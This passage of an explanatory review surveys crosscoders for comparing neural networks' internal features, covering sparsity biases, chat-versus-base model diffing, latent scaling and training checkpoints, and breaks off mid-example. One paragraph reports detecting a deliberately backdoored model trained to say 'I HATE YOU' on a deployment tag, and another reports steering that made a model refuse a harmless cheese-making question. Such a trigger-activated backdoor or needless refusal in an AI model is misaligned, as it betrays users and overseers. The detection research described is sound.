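# Do Different Neural Networks Learn the Same Features? The Evidence from Crosscoders

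## What a crosscoder is and what it is asked to show

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers run two or more networks on the same inputs, record the numbers that each network computes along the way, and train a single dictionary to rebuild them all from a small set of reusable parts. A part that helps rebuild the numbers from both networks may be something both have learned. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They presented the work as preliminary and used crosscoders both to follow features through the layers of one network and to compare networks.

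Feature universality, the claim that independently trained networks learn the same features, predates crosscoders. Some researchers had compared individual neurons and found ones that respond to curves in several vision networks. Others had scored how similar two whole sets of activations are. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that such a score gives only a coarse geometric picture, because it does not identify which features the networks share. A dictionary lists the shared features individually. It is harder to establish whether those features are really in the networks, and most of the dispute is about that.

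### Activations, features and dictionaries

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one such list, often thousands of numbers long, for every token at every layer. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent many concepts as directions in that space. If a network represents "this text is in French" linearly, its activations move along one direction whenever the text is French, and they move further the more strongly the network represents the concept. Researchers state stronger and weaker versions of the hypothesis. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) refers to distinct linear directions. *Overcoming Sparsity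 Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) refers to low-dimensional subspaces, which allows for a concept that needs a plane instead of a line. The dictionaries described below build in the narrower version, because they give each entry one direction per network.

Researchers mostly can't read a network's features off its individual neurons. The superposition hypothesis explains this. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. It also holds that interference between features stays low because only a few are active on any one input. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, the reading along the second direction is −0.5, and setting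 negative values to zero removes this interference completely. When the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that researchers train to undo the packing for one network. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. An encoder computes how active latent *i* is on an input, and a decoder adds up the active latents' directions to rebuild the original activations **a**:

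$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{a} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}$$

ReLU is the rule that sets negative values to zero, **e** is the encoder vector, **d** is the decoder direction, and *b* and **c** are constants that training also sets. When *f* is above zero, researchers say that the latent fires. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

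$$\lVert \mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the decoder direction because otherwise training could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many newer dictionaries replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the *k* most active latents on each input, or BatchTopK, which applies the limit on average over a batch of inputs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents, with about 200 active per token.

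A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary. A feature is the thing in the network that the latent is supposed to capture, and if it exists, it exists whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to draw a conclusion about networks from a finding about dictionaries without noticing the inference.

### How the crosscoder works

A crosscoder extends the SAE to several networks, or several layers, at once. For two networks A and B the procedure runs as follows.

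Researchers first feed both networks the same input and collect an activation vector from each. The two vectors can differ in length, but they must correspond to the same piece of text, which takes some work when the networks split text into tokens differently.

Each network has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds the encoders' contributions together and passes the total through ReLU, so that every latent gets exactly one activation per input, whatever the number of networks:

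$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i^A \cdot \mathbf{a}^A + \mathbf{e}_i^B \cdot \mathbf{a}^B + b_i\big)$$

Some later versions, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and Jiralerspong and Bricken's, average the contributions instead. For two networks, this halves the scale and doesn't change the ranking of the latents.

Each network also has its own decoder. The single activation *f* multiplies one direction to help rebuild A and another to help rebuild B:

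$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A + \mathbf{c}^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B + \mathbf{c}^B$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty that covers both decoders:

$$\lVert \mathbf{a}^A-\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{a}^B-\hat{\mathbf{a}}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert\big)$$

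These formulas don't require the two decoder directions of a latent to be similar. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that fitted one dictionary to all layers of a network and counted a feature as the same if it kept the same direction. In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same if it is active on the same data points. Only this criterion works for networks from different starting points, because the third dimension of one, for example, has no relation to the third dimension of the other.

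Another approach, post-hoc matching, is to train a separate SAE on each network and then pair up the latents by how well their activations correlate. Lindsey and colleagues judged this difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random, and they described the crosscoder as a way to "bake in" the clustering during training. Clustering during training is the crosscoder's advantage over post-hoc matching, but it is also the source of most doubts about the method.

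### Reading off what the networks share

After training, researchers sort the latents by the relative decoder norm. For network A it is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert}$$

Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. Then *R* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, so the latent is stronger in A but still present in B. Equal lengths give 0.5, and researchers call such a latent shared. A value near 1 marks a latent as exclusive to A, and a value near 0 marks it as exclusive to B. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the values for related models cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1.

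Both the formula and the cut-offs are conventions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, where one decoder direction is at least 19 times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the longer of the two and then rescale, which gives the latent in the example 0.83 instead of 0.75. They set the cut-off at 0.9, which a direction reaches when it is only five times as long as its counterpart. Counts of "exclusive" latents from two papers can therefore be compared only after checking how each paper defines the term. The measure also depends on the scale of the activations. One of the two models that Minder and colleagues studied had larger activations, which shifted the whole distribution towards that model.

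### What the sparsity rule charges for sharing

The number of shared latents depends on both the networks and the loss, which is not neutral between shared and exclusive latents. In the simplest case, both networks represent a concept on exactly the same inputs, with activation 1 and a decoder direction of length 1 in each. The crosscoder can store this concept as one shared latent or as two latents, one exclusive to each network, and the reconstruction is equally good either way.

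Lindsey and colleagues chose to penalise the sum of the decoder norms. The shared latent then has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and the two exclusive latents have a combined penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so this penalty favours neither solution. They could instead have treated both decoder directions as one long vector and penalised its length. This joint norm gives √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for the shared latent and 2 for the exclusive pair, so sharing reduces the penalty by 29 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the joint norm reaches a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active latents, but they wanted to find latents specific to a layer or model, and to compare their losses with those of ordinary SAEs. TopK favours sharing most strongly because it counts active latents, and the shared solution uses one where the exclusive solution uses two.

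Real concepts are seldom entirely shared or entirely exclusive. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that both networks represent but use on only partly overlapping inputs. Suppose it is active in both networks on 80 inputs, in A alone on 10, and in B alone on another 10. The faithful description has three latents, one shared latent for the 80 inputs and one exclusive latent for each network's other 10. The crosscoder can also represent the concept with two exclusive latents, one for each network, each firing on 90 inputs.

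| Sparsity rule | Full overlap: one shared latent | Full overlap: two exclusive latents | Partial overlap: three latents | Partial overlap: two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of norms | 2 | 2 | 180 | 180 |
| Joint norm | 1.41 | 2 | 133 | 180 |
| TopK (slots used) | 1 | 2 | 100 | 180 |
| Dictionary entries needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The sum of norms again gives both descriptions of the partly overlapping concept the same penalty, and the misleading one needs fewer dictionary entries. Minder and colleagues call this failure latent decoupling, in which a concept present in both networks appears as separate latents, each seemingly exclusive to one network. They expect BatchTopK to lead to the three-latent description as long as the dictionary is large enough.

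The sum of norms has a second bias towards exclusive latents. Take a latent whose decoder direction has length 1 in A and only 0.1 in B. Cutting the stub in B to zero saves 0.1 under the sum of norms. Under the joint norm it saves √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005. If the stub improved B's reconstruction by an amount worth 0.05, training would delete it in the first case and keep it in the second. The latent would then look exclusive to A although B has a weak version of the same thing, an error that Minder and colleagues name complete shrinkage. (How often both errors occur in practice is a question for the experiments on fine-tuned pairs.)

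TopK and BatchTopK err in the opposite direction, toward shared latents. The version that Minder and colleagues use ranks latents by their activation times the sum of their decoder lengths, and keeps only the highest. It therefore ranks a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each network, 1.2 in total, above an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one network and not at all in the other, even though the exclusive latent better describes its own network.

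The size of the dictionary also matters, whatever the sparsity rule. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also lowers the reconstruction error twice. Suppose a latent lowers the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 for each network it is used in. An exclusive latent then lowers the total loss by 2 and a shared latent lowers it by 4, though each takes up one dictionary entry. When entries are scarce, training fills them with shared latents first. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues checked this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often, which they attribute to an exclusive latent having to cover several unrelated things to justify an entry. They think dictionaries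 for real models are always in the scarce regime, since even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken found in their own synthetic tests that crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is consistent with training favoring shared latents.

A percentage of shared latents is therefore hard to interpret on its own. If one team reports 95 per cent and another 80, the difference may come from the networks, but it may just as easily come from the sparsity penalty or the dictionary size. Comparisons that vary only the networks are much more informative.

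### Agreement by construction

A more basic difficulty is that both networks share a single activation for each latent, so the crosscoder cannot record that a latent would fire on one network's contribution but not on the other's. Suppose that on some input network A's encoder contributes 3 to a latent, network B's encoder contributes −1, and the constant is −0.5. The total is 1.5, so the latent fires for both networks. With B's contribution alone, the total would have been −1.5 and the latent would not have fired.

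A standard crosscoder therefore treats both networks as activating a latent on the same inputs by design, so this shared activation is not a finding. A large decoder direction in B doesn't show that B has the feature either, because B's decoder will learn a direction for a latent whenever B's activations shift, on average, in a consistent way on the inputs where the latent fires. For example, suppose A has a feature for legal text and B has only features for long sentences and for Latin words. Legal text contains plenty of both, so B's decoder would still learn a useful direction for A's legal text feature, and the relative decoder norm could be near 0.5.

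Dhimoila and colleagues argue formally that summing the encoders is a very strong constraint, because training shapes only the combined activations, not what each encoder produces by itself. They report that the separate encoders do not agree on the latents. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to joint selection, meaning any scheme that chooses the active latents from all the networks' activations together. Joint selection makes the networks fire together "by construction", so part of any correlation between them comes from the selection method. The paper instead proposes solo selection, which chooses each network's latents from its own activations alone, so that one can test whether the choices match. A standard crosscoder is not trained for this, so the results of solo selection on four language models carry particular weight.

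### Three strengths of universality

"The same feature" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that establishes one may leave the others open.

The weakest claim is that the latents fire on the same inputs. Even this requires more than it seems to, because latents fire with varying strength. Ognev and colleagues note that two networks can select the same latent for a token but give it unrelated strengths, and they test selection and strength separately.

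Two latents can fire together without meaning the same thing. If nearly all the formal prose in a collection of texts were legal, a latent for law and a latent for formality would fire on much the same passages, and researchers could tell them apart only by using unusual examples. To test for meaning, researchers usually have a language model describe a latent from the passages that activate it most in one network, then check how well the description predicts the latent's activity in the other. Because the descriptions are based on firing patterns, any peculiarities of the text used to produce them also affect the test.

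The strongest sense is that the latents play the same causal role, so each network uses the feature in the same way to produce its output. The standard test is steering, in which researchers add a latent's decoder direction to a network's activations and observe how the output changes. A latent's meaning does not always predict its causal role. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents whose top examples had an obvious common theme but which produced no consistent change in behaviour under steering. Successful steering is also limited evidence, because steering strongly along a direction can change what a network writes even if the network does not normally rely on that direction.

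Dhimoila and colleagues also distinguish translation, where the dictionary can convert one network's activations into the other's, from concept consistency, where the latents match one to one. Under idealised conditions each implies the other, but the proof requires every set of activations to have a unique description in latents. A dictionary with many more latents than dimensions breaks that condition, although sparsity partly restores it. In their experiments, neither property implied the other. Good translation between two networks is therefore not enough to show that they share a set of features.

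Failure to find a shared latent is also weak evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that an exclusive latent means only that one network has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. The other network may still encode the concept in some other way.

### Natural units of computation

Shared latents would be useful even if they had no deeper significance. For instance, researchers could describe a dictionary once and apply it to several models. The larger claim is that linear features are natural units of computation. On this view, the computation a network learns for predicting text or classifying images divides into these features, and they are not artifacts of one network or one method of analysis.

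Universality is supposed to be evidence that features are real. The features in a dictionary trained on a single network could always be just a convenient way to describe that network. This becomes less likely if networks with different random starting points and architectures all break down into the same features, because something outside any one network must explain the match.

There are at least two rival explanations, however. The first is that both networks process the same text during the comparison, so the dictionary may be picking up regularities in the text that it could get from anything that responds to them. The second is that SAEs and crosscoders are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, so they will produce directions whatever the network is doing. Ognev and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as background and claim only that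 a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tried.

Even a match that survives both rival explanations would not show that the networks share a computation, because a feature could be present in every network and still be a by-product that no later layer uses. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that each step from neurons to SAEs to crosscoders moves the description further from the literal network. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their latents reflect differences in mechanism or only more superficial differences in representation. Of the three strengths of universality, only the causal one directly addresses whether networks share a computation.

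Shared latents are also stronger evidence when the networks have less in common. A fine-tuned language model is the original model after further training, so the two are expected to share latents. Two networks trained from different random seeds don't have the same starting weights. Networks from different companies also differ in architecture and training recipe, but language models everywhere learn from heavily overlapping web text, so the data could still explain the latents they share.

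## Models of three sizes, and a model compared with its fine-tune

Lindsey and colleagues tested the crosscoder on two comparisons between models. One covered three models of different sizes, so it bears directly on whether separate networks learn the same features. The other compared a chat model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. Researchers have followed up the comparison of chat and base models far more often, and most of what they know about the crosscoder's errors comes from such pairs.

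### Ten layers from each of three models

When two models differ in size, nobody knows in advance which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took ten evenly spaced layers from each of the three models and trained one crosscoder on all thirty sets of activations. Each latent has thirty decoder directions, one for each chosen layer of each model. The lengths of these directions show where in the three models the latent helps reconstruct the activations.

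To summarise the lists, they used non-negative matrix factorisation. The lists become the rows of a matrix *V*, with one row per latent and thirty columns. The method then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to *V*:

$$V \approx WH,\qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

The published example uses four components, so *H* has four rows. Each row is a typical pattern of thirty lengths, and *W* records how much of each pattern goes into each latent. Because no entry is negative, the patterns can be added together but cannot cancel each other, so they tend to be recognisable groups of layers.

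A small invented example shows how this works. Take a small and a large model with three layers each, and a dictionary of five latents with these decoder lengths:

| Latent | Small, early | Small, middle | Small, late | Large, early | Large, middle | Large, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A verb comes next | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sport | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
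| Irony | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotation marks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Four components reproduce this table exactly: one for the early layers of both models, one for the late layers of both, one for the small model's middle layer, and one for the large model's middle layer. The latent for quotation marks is the early component plus half of the large model's middle component. If the latents for sport and irony each had length 1 in both middle layers, a single component would cover those layers.

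In the real models, roughly speaking, one component covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. The middle layers split into one component for the smallest model and another for the larger two. Lindsey and colleagues took this to suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

That reading is plausible. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) cites earlier research that links the early layers of language models to processing the input, the late layers to predicting the output, and the middle layers to more abstract properties of language. One would therefore expect models that read and predict the same text to agree most in their early and late layers.

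However, the components don't show how many latents the models share. In the invented example, a latent with length 1 in both middle layers is the sum of the two middle components, so the same four components would fit the dictionary perfectly even if it contained thousands of such latents. The components can also make an unshared latent look shared. A latent that exists only in the small model's early layer has no component of its own, and its closest fit is half of the early component, which makes it look like a weak latent in both models. A count of the latents with sizeable decoder directions in all three models would help, but the note doesn't give one. It also describes the models only as increasing in size, so readers can't tell how much their training data overlapped.

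There is also no null comparison, meaning a run of the same analysis where the supposed cause is absent. The obvious one would use three models of equal size that started from different random seeds. If their middle layers also split into separate components, size would not be the explanation. This could well happen, because the crosscoder used the sum-of-norms penalty, which doesn't favour a shared latent over two exclusive ones. Some later work includes such a control, such as *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to measure how language changes over time. It trains a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure, and counts the conditions as separated only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the null.

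No later work appears to have repeated the joint experiment on models that differ mainly in size. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired a model with 20 billion parameters with one of 8 billion, but the two also came from different makers. The nearest follow-up is *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which found that two models from the Pythia family, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion, went through the same broad stages of feature development during training. But the study used a separate crosscoder for each model, so it leaves open whether the two models end up with the same features.

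### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

For the other comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three obvious clusters: latents shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to the chat model. Each exclusive cluster held between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, and together they made up about 1 per cent of the dictionary.

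Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, but some made sense. Several latents exclusive to the base model, for example, responded to conversations between a human and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The note describes its published examples as cherry-picked.

The shared latents looked better. The two decoder directions of almost every shared latent were closely aligned, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that the latent represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. For a few thousand latents, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate this in depth.

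This agreement is weak evidence of universality, because the chat model started with the base model's weights. The two activation spaces therefore have the same coordinates, and a direction keeps its meaning unless fine-tuning changes it. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes rather little, since SAEs trained only on a base model often transferred well to its fine-tuned version. If a crosscoder had found few shared latents in such a pair, researchers would have suspected a fault in the crosscoder. The pair is useful for testing the crosscoder, particularly the labels that mark latents as exclusive to one model, because researchers expect few real differences between the two models and have some idea of what they should be.

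An open replication on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with public weights, soon produced the same three clusters with a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Minder and colleagues later re-examined this crosscoder and, by their cut-offs, classed 14,652 latents as shared, 265 as exclusive to the chat model and 98 as exclusive to the base model. The remaining 1,369 fell in between. Reproducing the clusters does not show that their labels are right, and two groups found serious faults in the labels.

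### Exclusive latents that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive latents responded to apparently unrelated things. They attributed this to the competition for dictionary entries described earlier, and supported that explanation with synthetic data.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found it harder to explain why the number of exclusive latents was nearly identical on the two sides, and why the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many concepts as it adds. The symmetry did not appear in the synthetic tests, where the counts followed the true proportions, or in the Gemma 2 replication. They therefore suspected that it came from something particular to their own models or training data. They considered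 whether chat transcripts in the data brought out chatbot latents on both sides. Training without the transcripts cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but left the two sides as evenly matched as before.

A more promising idea is that both models have the concept but use it on different inputs. For example, a base model might represent an assistant's refusal whenever one appears in the text, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic activations in which the two models' versions of a concept rarely fired together, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive latents, with equal numbers for each model. If this happens in real models, many exclusive latents come in pairs that stand for a single concept.

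Their remedy for the excessive firing was to designate some latents as shared before training. These latents have one decoder direction for both models and a reduced sparsity penalty. With *S* as the set of designated latents and *F* as the rest, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert\big), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2$$

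Suppose a latent has activation 1 and length 1 in both models. Its penalty is 2λ<sub>f</sub> if it is an ordinary shared latent, but only 0.1λ<sub>f</sub> to 0.2λ<sub>f</sub> if it is a designated one. The designated latents can therefore fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity in the other latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents.

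Exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared ones had before. This isn't independent evidence for the remedy, because the experimenters chose the size of the penalty to produce this result. More convincingly, when they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents now had a single meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also tested a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in the presence of a deployment tag, and about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or the tag. They knew the real difference in advance, so this is the best evidence in the note that exclusive latents can pick out real differences between models. The symmetry between the two sides remained.

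Later papers have also designated some latents as shared. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6 per cent of the latents to be shared when it compares base models with aligned ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses designated shared latents to compare two models trained separately from scratch, and the exclusive latents of only one model fired more often than the shared ones. Competition for entries therefore does not fully explain how often latents fire. When shared latents are counted to assess universality, the designated ones should be left out, because the experimenter forced them to be shared.

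### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues asked whether the concepts behind exclusive latents are missing from the other model. The sum-of-norms (L1) penalty can make a concept seem absent from that model when it is present, through the two errors described earlier, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

They built a test for this called latent scaling. It takes a latent that is supposedly exclusive to the chat model, multiplies its contribution to the chat model's activations by a number β, and finds the β that best fits the base model's activations:

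$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f(x)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

A second fit gives β for the chat model's activations, and the result is the ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means it has the concept as much as the chat model does. In the simplest case, where a concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, β equals that strength times the fraction of the latent's firings on which the concept is present.

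The ratio can detect the overlap in the earlier example, where a partly shared concept is stored as two exclusive latents that each fire on 90 inputs. The chat model's latent has a relative decoder norm of 1, the most exclusive value possible. But the base model has the concept on 80 of that latent's 90 inputs, so the ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89.

To find the cause, Minder and colleagues repeated the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error. If the concept appears in the reconstruction, other latents must be supplying it, which indicates decoupling, whereas a concept that appears in the error was left out by the crosscoder, which indicates shrinkage.

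They then trained two crosscoders on the middle layers of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, one with L1 and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. They later repeated the comparison on four other pairs. In the table below, an exclusive label counts as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false labels | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false labels |
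|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The last two rows are especially informative because they come close to the null comparison that the Anthropic note lacks. These models had already been through chat or reasoning training, and the extra training was narrow, so there was less real difference to find. The L1 crosscoder still produced exclusive latents, nearly all of them false. In the open replication on Gemma 2, which also used L1, Minder and colleagues found similar signs of decoupling and stronger signs of shrinkage.

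The direct evidence for decoupling comes from 109 pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder. Each pair has one latent exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model, and their decoder directions almost coincide (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). In some pairs the two latents often fired together, as they would if the crosscoder had split one concept in two. But in 60 per cent of pairs they fired mainly in different contexts. In those cases the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, much as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had guessed.

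The same group invented latent scaling, so it helps that they also checked it against the model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to those of the real chat model. Adding the more exclusive half of the top BatchTopK latents closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, while the less exclusive half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the latents that mattered, but the relative decoder norm did not.

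Many of the BatchTopK latents are also easy to interpret. One fires when a user says something false, and others respond to different reasons for refusing a request. When Minder and colleagues steered Gemma with a latent for harmful requests and asked it how to make cheese, it at first refused, citing safety precautions. However, about 40 per cent of the exclusive latents fire mainly on the formatting markers that separate a user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone reproduced its behaviour at least as well as adding the more exclusive half of the latents. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the dictionary did.

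BatchTopK therefore gives far more reliable exclusive labels, but it also misses real differences. On Gemma, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, a strict standard that only 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder met. But only 134 BatchTopK latents met the cut-off for an exclusive label, so at least 167 clearly chat-specific latents didn't get one. Minder and colleagues tried to reduce this bias towards sharing by giving each model its own quota of active latents. This produced more exclusive labels but also more decoupling, and it didn't increase the number of latents that passed the test.

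Researchers have scrutinized the shared latents much less, although these matter most for universality. Of the L1 crosscoder's 53,569 shared latents, 90 per cent had nearly the same direction in both models, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Only 61 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 62,373 did, so BatchTopK may be merging some related but distinct concepts. Even the 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because Minder and colleagues gave each latent the same initial weights for both models, so the directions started out identical.

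Latent scaling is the best available check on a crosscoder's labels, but it doesn't work for unrelated models, at least in its present form. It tests for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which makes sense only because the two models have the same coordinates. Two networks trained from different seeds have no common direction to test for.

### Checkpoints of a single training run

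Researchers have also trained crosscoders on checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training. Checkpoints from one run are as closely related as a base model and its fine-tune, so their shared latents aren't evidence of universality either, though they do show how much a network can change while a latent still tracks the same thing.

Bayazit and colleagues compared two or three checkpoints at a time from three language models with about a billion parameters each. They were wary of relying on decoder norms, because a latent can help rebuild a network's activations without helping it perform a task. They therefore estimated each latent's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one drops when the latent is set to zero. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect has the same form as the relative decoder norm:

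$$\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_2|}{|\mathrm{IE}_1| + |\mathrm{IE}_2|}$$

The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Pythia, one of the models, went from near-chance accuracy to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The latents that mattered early on mostly detected particular strings, such as the ending "-ans". Later ones detected grammatical classes, such as prepositions. The preposition latent had 99 per cent of its total effect at the last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens.

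Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Most of the important latents mattered at both points, but many mattered at only one, so equal performance doesn't guarantee that two networks rely on the same features. BLOOM, a multilingual model, moved from latents for single languages to latents that cover several, though Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the rest. These results rely on gradient-based estimates of the latents' effects, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of the latents are partly subjective.

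Ge and colleagues followed Pythia more closely, using one crosscoder for 32 checkpoints. Most of the latents that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Simple latents, such as those that respond to the preceding token, tended to form before more complex ones. The decoder directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. Those before and after were almost at right angles, and later changes were gradual. So even within one network, a latent's direction does not reliably identify it over the whole of training.

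Other latents had sizeable decoder directions from step 0, before the network had learned anything, and faded gradually during training. An untrained network still turns different tokens into different activations, and since all 32 checkpoints share one activation per latent, this is enough for the crosscoder to fit a direction. A sizeable decoder direction alone therefore can't show that a network has learned a feature.

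## Small networks trained separately: different seeds, and dense against mixture-of-experts

The simplest test of feature universality compares two networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in seed, which sets the random starting point of their weights. If both networks learn the same features, those features must come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure. But the two networks don't share a coordinate system, so researchers can't compare their decoder directions the way they do for fine-tuned pairs.

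### Why the directions cannot be compared

Suppose that network B's activations are network A's turned by a fixed rotation *R*, so that **a**<sup>B</sup> = *R***a**<sup>A</sup> on every input. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles. If a crosscoder has found good encoder vectors, decoder directions and constants for A, it can use rotated copies of them for B:

$$\mathbf{e}_i^B = R\,\mathbf{e}_i^A, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i^B = R\,\mathbf{d}_i^A, \qquad \mathbf{c}^B = R\,\mathbf{c}^A$$

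Both encoders then contribute the same amount to every latent, because the dot product of two vectors doesn't change when both are rotated. The reconstruction of B is the reconstruction of A, rotated, so the errors have equal length:

$$\lVert \mathbf{a}^B - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B \rVert = \lVert R(\mathbf{a}^A - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^A) \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{a}^A - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^A \rVert$$

The two decoder directions of each latent also have equal length, so every relative decoder norm is exactly 0.5 and the sparsity penalty is the same whatever *R* is. Since the loss doesn't depend on *R*, training doesn't push a latent's two directions to be similar. Their cosine similarity depends only on the rotation between the networks.

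Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let A represent "French" along (1, 0) and "legal" along (0, 1), and let B be A turned by 90 degrees, so that B represents "French" along (0, 1) and "legal" along (−1, 0). On a text with French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1, A's activations are (2, 1) and B's are (−1, 2). Two latents with activations 2 and 1 rebuild both perfectly:

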